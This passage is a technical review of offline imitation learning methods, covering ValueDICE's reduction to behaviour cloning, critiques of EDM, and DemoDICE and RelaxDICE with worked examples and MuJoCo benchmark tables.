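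Li and Xu nevertheless suggest that BC is probably optimal for the MuJoCo walking tasks, because a robot that falls over resembles a learner that goes off the cliff. The analogy is weak because even a perfect learner keeps landing in random new states in the cliff environments, while a simulated robot's next state is almost entirely determined by its current state and action. Their own explanation of BC's good results, discussed below, depends on this difference.

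### No guidance outside the recordings

The lower bound applies to every offline algorithm, but ValueDICE also has a more specific limitation. As the ring environment showed, without the replay mixture its objective depends on the policy's actions only in recorded states. If a robot tilts into an unrecorded posture, the gradient for its action there is zero. A neural network still produces an action there by generalising from the recorded states, as it would under BC.

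ValueDICE's objective is derived from the learner's whole occupancy, and the exact KL divergence penalises a learner for leaving the expert's states. But the penalty is infinite for every learner that leaves, so it can't favour one that returns to them over one that doesn't. Li and Xu conclude that offline ValueDICE cannot gain the main benefit of occupancy matching, which is learning what to do after a mistake. Theory that explains the success of online matching therefore does not explain ValueDICE's offline results.

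### Two reductions to BC

The first formal result covers tabular problems, where the policy and ν have a separate entry for every state-action pair, with γ = 0. The Bellman term then disappears and leaves

J(π,ν) = log E_E[exp ν(s,a)] − E[ν(s,ã)],

where s is a recorded state and ã is an action drawn from π. Li and Xu show that BC's solution, which copies the frequency of each action in each recorded state, is a global optimum. Their printed formula has sums over the data where averages belong, which would let J fall without limit for any policy. With averages, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a slightly stronger result. The minimum over ν is minus the average, over recorded states, of the KL divergence from the learner's action probabilities to the recorded frequencies. BC minimises the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. Both reach zero only when the learner copies the frequencies,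 so at γ = 0 ValueDICE is a form of BC with a different loss.

ValueDICE normally uses γ = 0.99, and setting γ to zero removes the future from the objective. Li and Xu argue that the reduction should also hold for γ > 0, because the objective still gives no guidance in unvisited states, but they do not prove it and describe a proof as technically challenging. The claim is easy to believe in the tabular case with a deterministic expert. As in the two-state example, any probability on an unrecorded action in a recorded state sends J to minus infinity, while copying the expert keeps J finite, provided the data also cover how the episode ends. In practice ν stays finite, so the argument is weaker for neural networks.

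The second result replaces the KL divergence with the ℓ1 distance, which is always finite. Let d_t be the distribution over state-action pairs at step t. For a tabular task with a finite horizon H, a deterministic expert and one expert trajectory, the problem is to minimise

Σ_t Σ |d_t^π(s,a) − d̂_t^E(s,a)|,

where d̂_t^E puts all its weight on the pair recorded at step t. Li and Xu state that BC's policy is the unique global optimum, and they conjecture that similar results hold for other adversarial methods. The formal version in their appendix also requires the learner to choose uniformly at random in every state that the trajectory does not contain at that step. This rules out any attempt to recover from a mistake.

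If transitions are deterministic, the result follows immediately because copying the recorded actions reproduces the trajectory, which makes the distance zero. With random transitions, the result can fail, because the printed proof accounts for an action's effect on only one later step. Suppose a task has three steps. The expert's first action leads to the recorded second state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state from which there is no return, while another action always leads to the recorded second state. From there, copying the expert keeps the learner on the recorded path. Copying the first action too gives a distance of 0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, while the other action gives 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The theorem therefore supports the reduction for deterministic tasks, which is how Li and Xu use it, but not for every tabular task with a finite horizon. An offline learner could not have found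 the better solution anyway, since the recording doesn't show where the other action leads.

### Repeating the offline test

If the two methods have the same solution, something else must explain why ValueDICE did better. Li and Xu reran both methods offline on MuJoCo tasks with one complete expert trajectory and five random seeds, using the expert data and ValueDICE code that Kostrikov and colleagues had published. ValueDICE again did better, but the learning curves showed BC performing well early in training and then declining, a sign of overfitting. When they added a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, BC did about as well as ValueDICE, and both nearly matched the expert.

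Li and Xu also changed BC's policy. In the original comparison, BC learned a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the same hidden layers produced its mean and covariance. Li and Xu found that this version performed very poorly because learning the covariance interfered with learning the mean. They instead used a deterministic policy trained to minimise the squared error of its actions. They accept that the original choice was meant to be fair, since ValueDICE also learns a stochastic policy. Without weight decay, BC still lost to ValueDICE even with the deterministic policy, though the change of policy may account for part of the original margin.

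ValueDICE's policy network already used orthogonal regularisation, a penalty (with a coefficient of 0.0001) that keeps the directions in each weight matrix from lining up. When Li and Xu removed the penalty, ValueDICE performed poorly too. Kostrikov and colleagues report using the same kind of regularisation for BC in the original test. Orthogonal regularisation and weight decay may work differently, and the Gaussian policy may have been the bigger problem. The new runs show that BC can match ValueDICE on these tasks, but they don't fully explain why BC lost in the original test.

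A variant of ValueDICE with γ = 0, which ignores where an action leads, could also beat BC trained without weight decay. ValueDICE's advantage over unregularised BC therefore does not require matching future states. Li and Xu also measured BC's squared error while ValueDICE was training and took the result as a sign that the methods are closely related. This is weaker evidence, because any good imitator will end up with a low error on the expert's actions.

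### The subsampled trajectories

Li and Xu then trained ValueDICE online. With one complete trajectory, its learning curves looked much like the offline ones, so the rollouts seem to have added little. In a harder test, they used ten expert trajectories but kept only one transition in every 20, which leaves 50 from a 1,000-step episode. ValueDICE failed on this data even though it could interact with the environment, while DAC, the older method with a discriminator and a replay buffer, still worked.

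They suspect an optimisation problem. DAC uses a target network, a slowly changing copy of the value network that makes training more stable, and ValueDICE does not. This is plausible, but DAC also has a discriminator and a separate reinforcement learner, so comparing the two complete algorithms cannot isolate the effect of the target network.

Incomplete coverage may also contribute to the failure. If the trajectory is complete, a learner that copies the expert stays on recorded state-action pairs. If it has gaps, even the expert visits pairs missing from the data, so its KL divergence from the recorded distribution is infinite. The replay mixture makes the divergence finite, but ValueDICE usually gives the buffer a weight of only 0.1. Whatever its cause, the failure undermines the idea that ValueDICE's good online results come from successful occupancy matching. Li and Xu think those results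 may depend on the method's close relation to BC.

### Why the MuJoCo tasks flatter BC

BC's success with one trajectory seems to contradict the usual account of compounding error. Li and Xu explain it by the way the simulator works. When transitions are deterministic, a learner that starts in a recorded state and copies the recorded actions will see only recorded states. It has no first mistake to compound. For tabular tasks of this kind, they give an upper bound on BC's shortfall of order

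min(H, |S|H/m),

where m is now the number of complete trajectories. The general bound is |S|H²/m, which is 1,000 times larger for a task of 1,000 steps. The number of states matters in the deterministic case only because the starting state is random. MuJoCo walking tasks have almost deterministic transitions, and their starting states lie in a small range, so one trajectory can tell the learner nearly everything it needs.

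This also helps to explain why BC looks so much worse in the GAIL paper, where Ho and Ermon subsampled their expert trajectories. The paper that introduced DAC also used subsampled trajectories. Subsampling removes states from BC's training data that the learner will certainly visit, even if nothing is random. Li and Xu say that subsampling generally has only a minor effect on adversarial methods, though ValueDICE is an exception. A claim that BC fails or succeeds on MuJoCo therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the trajectories were complete. Li and Xu recommend new benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states.

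The explanation is incomplete because it relies on a table that stores each recorded action exactly. A neural network with continuous actions will always be slightly off, so the robot will soon reach an unrecorded state. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites Simchowitz and colleagues on the difficulty of imitating a deterministic expert when transitions are deterministic and actions are continuous. Deterministic transitions therefore cannot fully explain BC's success on MuJoCo. The trained policies must also generalise well enough to nearby states to keep small errors small.

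### A state distribution without transitions

ValueDICE is not the only attempt to get more than BC out of expert data. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, introduced a method called EDM for learners that have neither rollouts nor any knowledge of the transitions, as may happen in medicine. It minimises

E_E[−log π(a|s) − log p(s)].

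The first term is BC's loss. The second is meant to make the policy visit the states the expert visits. Calculating which states a policy visits would require transitions or rollouts, so EDM takes p from the policy network instead. The network gives each action a score f(s,a), the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp f(s,a), and p(s) is proportional to the sum of exp f(s,a) over the actions. Jarrett and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing offline methods on control and healthcare tasks.

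Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* that p need not be related to the states the policy visits. Adding the same number to every action's score in a state changes p for that state but leaves the policy unchanged. For any policy, one can therefore choose these numbers to make p uniform over all states. For example, if no action ever changes the state, the learner stays where it started, but p can still be uniform.

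They also show that the second term can pull the learner away from the expert, even with unlimited data. In their example, one parameter θ sets the policy in two states. The probability of choosing the second of two actions is e^θ/(1 + e^θ) in state 1 and e^(θ/2)/(1 + e^(θ/2)) in state 2. The expert has θ = 1, so the policy class contains it. At θ = 1, BC's gradient is zero, but log p for state 2 has a gradient of about −0.245. The gradient for state 1 has the opposite sign, and the two cancel on average only if the expert spends about 42% of its time in state 2. That share depends on the transitions, which EDM never uses. EDM can therefore miss a policy that BC would recover.

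These objections do not apply to ValueDICE, because its objective contains recorded transitions and its derivation links ν to the learner's true occupancy. But they show that a term for the state distribution adds no information by itself. If EDM's experimental gains are real, the extra term may be acting as a regulariser, as seems to happen in ValueDICE. In a separate paper, the same four researchers had placed BC and ValueDICE in one class of algorithms and argued that they should have similar shortfalls. Li and Xu note that this argument mainly concerns unlimited data, while their own concerns finite recordings.

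### When the log loss is enough

The minimax bound has a quadratic factor, whereas Foster and colleagues proved linear growth for BC with the log loss, because the two results count data differently. Li and Xu's m is the number of state-action pairs, while Foster and colleagues' n is the number of complete trajectories. If the horizon H is about 1/(1−γ), n trajectories contain roughly nH pairs, and |S|/((1−γ)²m) becomes |S|H/n, which is linear in H. This conversion is rough because successive pairs in a trajectory are not independent.

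For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. A table that uses the same policy at every step has log|Π| = |S|log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With a reward of at most 1 per step, R is H, so the bound is again of order |S|H/n, up to logarithmic factors. A separate table for each step makes log|Π| H times larger, which accounts for the quadratic growth in that case.

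The proof considers whole trajectories. The sum of −log π(a|s) along a trajectory is the negative log-likelihood of all the expert's choices in it, so minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole trajectories. If the expert is deterministic, the learner and the expert follow the same path until their first disagreement. The chance of any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and the learner loses at most R when one occurs. The classical bound has two factors of T, and the one for the number of chances to go wrong disappears because the data limit the chance of making any mistake in the whole trajectory.

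This guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies partially observable tasks and finds that BC's error depends strongly on the horizon, while DAgger's depends on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence when the learner could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that errors compound more because the policy class lacks the expert, which more recordings would not fix, than because data is scarce.

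Mistakes by the expert can be even more damaging. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that each recorded action comes from a noise distribution with probability η, and that the goal is to match the expert's performance without the noise. Once η exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of trajectories that offline learning requires grows as (1 − η)^−(H+2). With a horizon of 100, this factor is about 190 when 5% of the actions are noisy and more than 46,000 when 10% are. BC achieves the best possible rate, so offline ValueDICE could not avoid the exponential growth either. Querying the noisy expert during the learner's own rollouts, as DAgger does, reduces the growth to polynomial. This result does not support online ValueDICE, which doesn't query the expert.

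In continuous control, changing the policy can improve behavioural cloning without occupancy matching. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small supervised error can grow as 2^H, and that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces this growth. Policies that commit to several actions at a time do this automatically, and a policy that acts on delayed states gets the same reduction.

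### What a defender of occupancy matching can reply

In Li and Xu's account, occupancy matching reduces to BC because the learner has no information outside the expert's path. This doesn't show that occupancy matching is a bad objective, and it might still do better than BC in a setting where the learner has that information.

Supplementary data are the most practical source. *DexDICE* (2026) notes that such recordings may be suboptimal but still contain valuable information about transitions. In Kostrikov and colleagues' ring environment, for example, a recording of aimless wandering would show which direction leads back to the expert's states. An occupancy-matching method can use this information, whereas BC trained on the same recording would learn to wander. ValueDICE can already include such data in its replay mixture, and DemoDICE builds its objective around them. If an experiment gives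 the matching method supplementary data but gives BC only expert data, a difference in return may come from the data rather than the method.

Knowing the transitions would help even more, since the learner could plan a way back from states that nobody recorded. Li and Xu say that matching methods then need less expert data than BC under mild conditions, and that in some ideal cases the amount doesn't grow with the horizon. But this advantage can't hold for every problem. Foster and colleagues construct one with two states and two actions where the shortfall is at least of order H/n, even if the learner knows the transitions, can query the expert and can recover from mistakes.

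A defender of occupancy matching can also restrict the environment. The minimax bound allows the worst possible environment, so a suitable assumption can exclude the hard cases. SPOIL, a later offline method, gets its guarantees this way. But an assumption favours occupancy matching only if it helps it more than it helps BC. Assuming deterministic transitions doesn't do this, because BC can then succeed as well.

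## DemoDICE: adding imperfect demonstrations to get a convex problem

Offline ValueDICE has no information about what happens away from the expert's path, so an obvious remedy is to give the learner more recordings. Expert trajectories are hard to collect, but failed attempts, early training runs and random movements of the same robot are often easy to collect. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) combines a small set of expert data, labelled as such, with supplementary data of unknown quality, some of which may be just as good. Training is entirely offline.

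Kim and colleagues argue that offline methods are very unstable when they use only expert data, because these data cover only a small part of the environment and the learner easily strays outside it. Li and Xu's results suggest that this is not true of every task, since regularised BC nearly matched the expert on MuJoCo with one complete trajectory. Supplementary data should matter more when starting states vary widely, transitions are random or the expert recordings have gaps.

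### A pseudo-reward that stays fixed

DemoDICE tries to match the expert's occupancy while staying close to the recordings as a whole. Let d^U be the distribution of all the recordings, expert and supplementary together. The objective is

max over d of −KL(d‖d^E) − αKL(d‖d^U),

where d is the learner's occupancy measure and α sets the strength of the second penalty. Some later papers, such as *CEIL* (2023), write this penalty with the occupancy of the policy that collected the supplementary data. The algebra is the same, but including the expert data has an advantage. If they make up 1% of the recordings, d^E/d^U can't exceed 100 anywhere, so the recordings always cover the expert.

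Both divergences are averages over d of a log ratio. Since log(d/d^E) = log(d/d^U) − log(d^E/d^U), the objective becomes

E_d[log(d^E/d^U)] − (1 + α)KL(d‖d^U).

The first term is the average of a pseudo-reward, r(s,a) = log(d^E(s,a)/d^U(s,a)), which is high for state-action pairs that are more common in the expert data than in the recordings overall. The learner needs to estimate it only once because it compares two fixed datasets, whereas GAIL's pseudo-reward has the learner's occupancy in the denominator and so changes whenever the policy does. The estimate requires the expert's actions, so DemoDICE can't learn from recordings of the expert's states alone, as *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) points out.

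The problem now looks like offline reinforcement learning, with a reward to maximize and a penalty for leaving the data. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how to solve that problem without adversarial training. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DemoDICE as an extension of OptiDICE.

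### How the max-min disappears

The learner can't choose just any d, because an occupancy measure must satisfy the Bellman flow constraint. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each state a multiplier ν(s) and add ν(s) times the violation to the objective. After collecting terms, this gives

max over d, min over ν, of (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + E_d[A(s,a)] − (1 + α)KL(d‖d^U),

where A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ν(s')] − ν(s).

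If ν is a value function for the pseudo-reward, then A is an advantage, the gain from taking action a compared with the usual value of the state.

This is still a saddle-point problem, but the objective is concave in d and the constraints are linear, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the answer if Slater's condition holds. It holds here if some valid occupancy measure is positive on every pair. Yu and colleagues follow OptiDICE and DemoDICE in assuming that every state is reachable, which guarantees this.

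With ν fixed, the best d has a formula. The derivative of the objective with respect to d(s,a) is A(s,a) − (1 + α)(log(d(s,a)/d^U(s,a)) + 1). At the maximum it must be the same for every pair, because the shares have to add up to one. Hence

d(s,a) = d^U(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/(1 + α)) / Z, where Z = E_U[exp(A(s,a)/(1 + α))]

and E_U is an average over the recordings. Putting this back into the objective leaves a problem in ν alone, which Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, state as

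min over ν of L(ν) = (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + (1 + α) log E_U[exp(A(s,a)/(1 + α))].

The first term is linear in ν, and so is A, apart from the fixed pseudo-reward. The logarithm of an average of exponentials of such functions is convex, so L is convex and every local minimum is global.

The derivative of L shows what the minimisation does. With respect to ν(s), it equals

(1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s',a')d(s',a') − Σ_a d(s,a),

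where d comes from the formula above. This is the violation of the flow constraint at s. If d puts more time into a state than the arrivals there can account for, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises ν(s). That lowers A for every action in the state, and d spends less time there. The minimisation stops when d is a valid occupancy measure.

ValueDICE alternates between updating a policy and a function of state-action pairs, whereas the policy doesn't appear in L. DemoDICE's ν also depends only on the state, so L needs no sampled next action. Adding a constant to ν changes the two terms of L by equal and opposite amounts, so the data determine ν only up to a constant.

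The recordings must still show how an episode ends. If a recorded trajectory just stops, the data include a transition into its last state but no action taken from it. There may then be no occupancy measure on the recorded pairs that satisfies the flow constraint, and if there is none, a tabular ν can lower L without limit. Adding an absorbing state with its own recorded steps removes this problem, as it does for ValueDICE.

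### Where the convexity comes from

The problem is convex because DemoDICE searches over occupancy measures instead of policies, and it would stay convex without the supplementary data. With only expert data, d^U = d^E and the pseudo-reward is zero everywhere. If the data also satisfy the flow constraint, a constant ν minimises L and every recorded pair gets the same weight, so exact DemoDICE reduces to BC for any γ and α. Supplementary data make the convex problem worth solving because they give the learner a reason to weight some recordings more than others.

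Changing the objective can easily make the problem non-convex. For example, we could add a reward of βKL(d‖d^B) for staying away from bad demonstrations with distribution d^B. The coefficient 1 + α then becomes 1 + α − β, so the problem in d is no longer concave once β exceeds 1 + α. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) studies this kind of objective.

### An example with one state

Suppose there is one state and two actions, and γ = 0. The expert chooses the first action 90% of the time, so d^E = (0.9, 0.1), and the recordings as a whole contain both actions equally often, so d^U = (0.5, 0.5). The pseudo-rewards are log 1.8 = 0.59 and log 0.2 = −1.61. Since there is only one state, ν cancels out of L, and the formula for d reduces to

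d(a) ∝ d^U(a)(d^E(a)/d^U(a))^(1/(1+α)).

When α = 0, the right-hand side is d^E. When α = 1, it contains the square roots of 1.8 and 0.2, which are in the ratio 3 to 1.

| α | Weights d/d^U on the two actions | Learner's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 and 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.27 and 0.73 | 0.63 and 0.37 |
| 9 | 1.11 and 0.89 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

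At α = 1, the learner's KL divergence is 0.09 from the expert and 0.13 from the recordings, which add up to 0.22. Copying the expert would make these divergences 0 and 0.37. The minimum of L is 2 log 0.894, or −0.22, so the problem in ν has the same value as the original problem in d.

A larger α therefore makes the learner worse at imitation, even with unlimited data. As α goes to infinity, the weights become equal and DemoDICE becomes BC on all the recordings, good and bad. Yu and colleagues object to the penalty for this reason, and say it needs careful tuning when the supplementary data are poor, because a large α keeps the learner too close to bad behaviour and a small α lets it drift from the data.

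The second half of this objection needs qualification. The formula multiplies d^U by a weight, so d is zero on every unrecorded pair even when α = 0. A policy network may still leave the recordings, but through its own errors. More directly, a small α spreads the weights further apart. If A is 4 higher for one pair than for another, its weight is 55 times as large at α = 0 and 7 times as large at α = 1. With extreme weights, a few recordings dominate the training, and errors in the pseudo-reward matter more.

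### Training in three stages

Chu and colleagues set out the algorithm in three stages. The first trains a discriminator c to tell expert pairs from pairs in all the recordings. As in GAIL, the pseudo-reward is log c − log(1 − c), but DemoDICE trains c only once. ValueDICE has no explicit pseudo-reward. In the one-state example, a perfect discriminator would output 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 for the first action.

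In the second stage, the algorithm draws batches of recorded transitions and updates ν by gradient descent on L. The third stage trains the policy by weighted BC, which minimises

−E_U[w(s,a) log π(a|s)], with w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a)/(1 + α)).

This w leaves out the factor 1/Z in the formula for d. Leaving it out doesn't change the best policy, because the factor multiplies every weight by the same number. Chu and colleagues update ν and the policy in the same loop, but the policy never influences ν, so one could equally well finish training ν before starting on the policy.

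Since w is proportional to d/d^U, averaging over the recordings with these weights amounts to averaging over d. The third stage is therefore ordinary BC, applied to an imaginary expert whose occupancy solves the convex problem. DemoDICE gets BC's stable training but also its weakness, since the loss doesn't depend on where the network's mistakes lead. The supplementary data can include states off the expert's path, but they receive little total weight if the imaginary expert rarely visits them.

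### What the transitions add

One could skip the second stage and weight each recording by the discriminator's ratio, d^E/d^U. Fitting ν is worthwhile only if it improves on these weights, and a small example shows how it can.

Suppose a robot starts on course, where it can continue or leave. Off course, it can return or remain. Each action always succeeds, and γ = 0.9. Nearly all the recordings come from a random policy, so each on-course action has a 0.275 share of the data and each off-course action a 0.225 share. Suppose the discriminator gives pseudo-rewards of 1.3 for continuing, −3 for leaving and −6 for each off-course action, because there is no expert data off course.

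Weighting by the ratio alone gives returning to the course and remaining off it the same weight, so the cloned policy returns half the time. Minimising L with α = 0 makes ν about 1.6 higher on course than off course, which gives returning 4.3 times the weight of remaining, and the policy returns with probability 0.81. With α = 1, the probability is 0.68. The pseudo-rewards imply that the expert spends very little time off course. Given how often the recordings leave the course, the learner can come close to matching the expert only by returning quickly.

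If leaving the course also had a pseudo-reward of −6, ν would be the same in both states and the robot would again return half the time. The recovery behavior DemoDICE learns therefore depends on the discriminator's outputs for pairs the expert never visited, where the discriminator can only extrapolate.

### The discriminator must not be exact

An exact discriminator would give those pairs a pseudo-reward of minus infinity. If the expert is deterministic, KL(d‖d^E) is infinite for every occupancy measure except d^E itself, because any other policy eventually takes an action the expert never takes. The solution is therefore d^E for every α, and all recordings outside the expert's behaviour have zero weight. In the one-state example, α mattered because the expert used both actions.

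Finite data make this worse. The example command for the Hopper robot in KAIST-AILab's official code, *DemoDICE and LobsDICE*, builds supplementary data from 100 expert trajectories and 500 random ones. Suppose the learner also has one labelled expert trajectory, and all 601 are equally long. Expert behaviour makes up 101/601 of the recordings, so the correct ratio on expert pairs is about 6, and ratio-weighted BC can use all 101 expert trajectories. But a discriminator that memorises the labelled trajectory assigns it a ratio of 601 and the other 100 expert trajectories a ratio of zero, which reduces the method to BC on a single trajectory.

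*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) proves that WBCU, a form of BC weighted by a discriminator, can't do better than plain BC unless the discriminator is smooth, meaning that it gives similar outputs for similar pairs. DemoDICE also gets information from ν, but this result suggests that ν can't make up for a discriminator that memorises, since the pseudo-reward would already have excluded everything but the memorised pairs.

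The mixture of 100 and 500 trajectories also shows that "imperfect" supplementary data can contain many expert trajectories. A method that does well on it may have learned to recover from mistakes, or it may have found the 100 hidden expert trajectories and cloned them, which doesn't require occupancy matching.

### What convexity promises for a neural network

Chu and colleagues prove that DemoDICE converges when the number of states is finite, ν has a separate entry for each state, and the learner can compute the gradient of L exactly. The gradient changes at a rate of at most (1 + γ)²/(1 + α), so gradient descent with a fixed step size is stable. The error in the density ratio then falls in proportion to 1/√t after t updates. The proof also assumes that L rises at least quadratically as ν moves away from the set of minimisers. The constant in the bound depends on how fast L rises, so convergence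 could be slow if L is nearly flat in some directions.

A neural network does not store a separate value for each state. L is still convex in the values ν(s), but these values are a nonconvex function of the network's weights, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The network may also be unable to represent the best ν. The same restriction applies to *GradientDICE*, a related method for estimating density ratios. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson claim convexity only for tables and linear functions, although they also tested neural networks.

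Another difficulty is that L contains both ν(s) and ν(s'), with opposite signs, and successive states of a robot are nearly identical inputs to a network. An update that raises ν(s) therefore tends to raise ν(s') too, which undoes part of its effect on A. *ODICE* (Mao, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that DICE methods typically perform much worse than the best offline methods that constrain only the choice of actions. To try to explain why, it separates the gradients through ν(s) and ν(s'), which it calls the forward and backward gradients.

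Convexity helps in practice because the target of the minimisation stays fixed. Neither the pseudo-reward nor L changes as the policy learns, so DemoDICE has no equivalent of the oscillations between GAIL's policy and discriminator. Kim and colleagues claim that replacing adversarial training with a direct convex optimisation substantially stabilises learning, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it finds the best policy.

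### Bias from a single next state

DemoDICE has a bias that Sun and colleagues criticised in ValueDICE. DemoDICE replaces the expectation E[ν(s')] inside an exponential with the value of the one recorded next state, which makes L too large on average wherever the next state is uncertain.

Unlike ValueDICE, DemoDICE has no noise from sampling the next action, so this bias disappears if transitions are deterministic, leaving only the smaller bias from taking the logarithm of a batch average.

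Suppose that two actions have the same pseudo-reward and are equally common in the recordings. γν(s') is always 0 after the safe action, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 after the risky one. Both actions have the same A, so they should have the same weight. With α = 0, however, the single-sample weight of the risky action averages 1.54 times that of the safe one, and weighted BC chooses the risky action 61% of the time. With α = 1, these figures fall to 1.13 and 53%. A larger α reduces the bias, but it also pulls the learner towards the supplementary data.

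The biased version of L is still convex, but minimising it gives the exact solution to a different problem, in which the learner can choose the next state as well as the action and incurs a KL penalty for making lucky outcomes more frequent. More training therefore does not correct the error. DualDICE's remedy would remove the bias from the exponential but bring back a saddle point. MuJoCo tasks barely test this weakness because their transitions are nearly deterministic.

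### The offline results

Kim and colleagues report promising results for DemoDICE on an extensive set of tasks, using expert and imperfect demonstrations. Chu and colleagues later tested DemoDICE as a component of their own method, AdaptDICE, which adds recordings of a different robot to the target robot's data and combines the two robots' density ratios. When AdaptDICE uses only the target robot's ratio, it is the same as DemoDICE.

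The target robots were a simulated UR5e arm and modified MuJoCo models, such as an Ant with a fifth leg. Each run had one labelled expert trajectory and a supplementary set that included unlabelled expert trajectories. All training was offline, and the scores are mean returns with standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Task | Supplementary trajectories | DemoDICE | AdaptDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
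| Hopper | 10 expert, 50 random | 2534 ± 200 | 2290 ± 329 |
| Ant | 1 expert, 100 random | 3922 ± 247 | 3673 ± 451 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 expert, 100 random | −2 ± 2 | 4171 ± 2659 |
| BlockLifting | 1 expert, 100 random | 12 ± 13 | 39 ± 14 |
| DoorOpening | 1 expert, 100 random | 58 ± 7 | 140 ± 31 |
| TableWiping | 10 expert, 50 random | 14 ± 13 | 20 ± 19 |

DemoDICE did slightly better on average than AdaptDICE, which also used another robot's data, on Hopper and Ant, but it learned nothing useful on HalfCheetah. The number of expert trajectories can't explain this difference by itself, because Ant had the same data mixture as HalfCheetah. AdaptDICE's success on HalfCheetah suggests that the target robot's data provided too little guidance there, but AdaptDICE's scores varied widely between seeds.

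These results don't show whether DemoDICE improves on BC, because Chu and colleagues gave no scores for BC on the labelled trajectory, BC on all the recordings or ratio-weighted BC. On HalfCheetah, BC on the labelled trajectory might have done better than DemoDICE, since Li and Xu found that one complete trajectory was nearly enough on the standard MuJoCo robots. On Hopper, where ten more expert trajectories were hidden in a set of 60, a good filter followed by BC might have been enough.

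A second experiment has the same ambiguity. When Chu and colleagues enlarged the supplementary set for HalfCheetah to 505 trajectories, AdaptDICE's score rose from 4171 to 10,106. They credit the additional imperfect data with improving the representation and reducing overfitting. But the larger set also contained five hidden expert trajectories instead of one. Adding four labelled expert trajectories to the original data raised the score to 9296, so the additional expert behaviour could account for most of the gain.

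The evidence clearly favors weighting the supplementary data over cloning all of it. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, a later version of the work on WBCU, shows that using imperfect data naively leaves a performance gap and that importance weighting removes it. It also reports better results than earlier methods. Its weights come from a discriminator, without a fitted ν. A test of what DemoDICE adds would have to compare it with ratio-weighted BC that uses the same recordings and discriminator. The supplementary data would also have to contain no hidden expert trajectories, so that only the transitions could explain an advantage.

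## When the supplementary data are poor: RelaxDICE, SMODICE, ReCOIL and later work

DemoDICE's penalty can pull the learner towards poor recordings, its pseudo-reward requires the expert's actions, and its discriminator can memorise a small expert dataset. Later methods change the objective to deal with these problems. They are all trained offline, and their policies are evaluated with rollouts.

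### Penalising only large ratios

Yu and colleagues argue that the learner only has to stay among the recorded state-action pairs and needn't visit each as often as it appears in the data. Their method, RelaxDICE, replaces DemoDICE's penalty KL(d‖d^U) with a divergence that ignores density ratios below a bound β.

The new penalty modifies an f-divergence, D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p/q)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence. RelaxDICE keeps the shape of f above β and continues it as a straight line below:

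f̃(u) = f(u) − f(β) + f'(β)(β − 1) if u ≥ β,

f̃(u) = f'(β)(u − 1) if u < β.

If no ratio exceeds β, the divergence is f'(β) times the average of d/d^U − 1 over the recordings, which is zero because both distributions add up to one. Yu and colleagues set β near the largest value of d^E/d^U so that the penalty is zero when the learner matches the expert.

In the earlier one-state example, the expert chose the first action 90% of the time and the recordings contained both actions equally often, so the largest ratio is 1.8. With β = 1.8, RelaxDICE recovers the expert for any α, whereas DemoDICE with α = 1 chooses the first action only 75% of the time. Even if β is too low, at 1.5, RelaxDICE with α = 1 chooses it 88% of the time.

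The problem remains convex because f̃ is convex, and the best weights again have a formula. With A the advantage from DemoDICE, they are

w = exp(A/(1 + α) − 1) if this exceeds β,

w = exp(A − 1 − α(log β + 1)) otherwise.

RelaxDICE therefore minimises a single convex function of ν and then trains the policy by weighted BC. Below the bound, α only scales the weights by a common factor, so their proportions match those in DemoDICE with α = 0. Above it, α compresses the weights. With exact density ratios and a large enough β, both RelaxDICE and DemoDICE with α = 0 would return d^E. The practical case for RelaxDICE is that it limits the extreme weights a poor discriminator can produce, without flattening the others.

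Yu and colleagues tested RelaxDICE with one labelled expert trajectory. On the walking robots, the supplementary data contained between 5 and 20 expert transitions for every 100 random ones. The scores below are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100.

| Robot, expert transitions per 100 random | RelaxDICE | DemoDICE | Ratio-weighted BC | BC on supplementary data | BC on expert data |
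|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 20 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, 5 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 20 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 26.3 | 39.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Ant, 20 | 91.9 | 77.9 | 61.7 | 66.2 | −8.3 |
| Ant, 5 | 43.2 | −5.3 | 29.0 | 28.0 | −8.3 |

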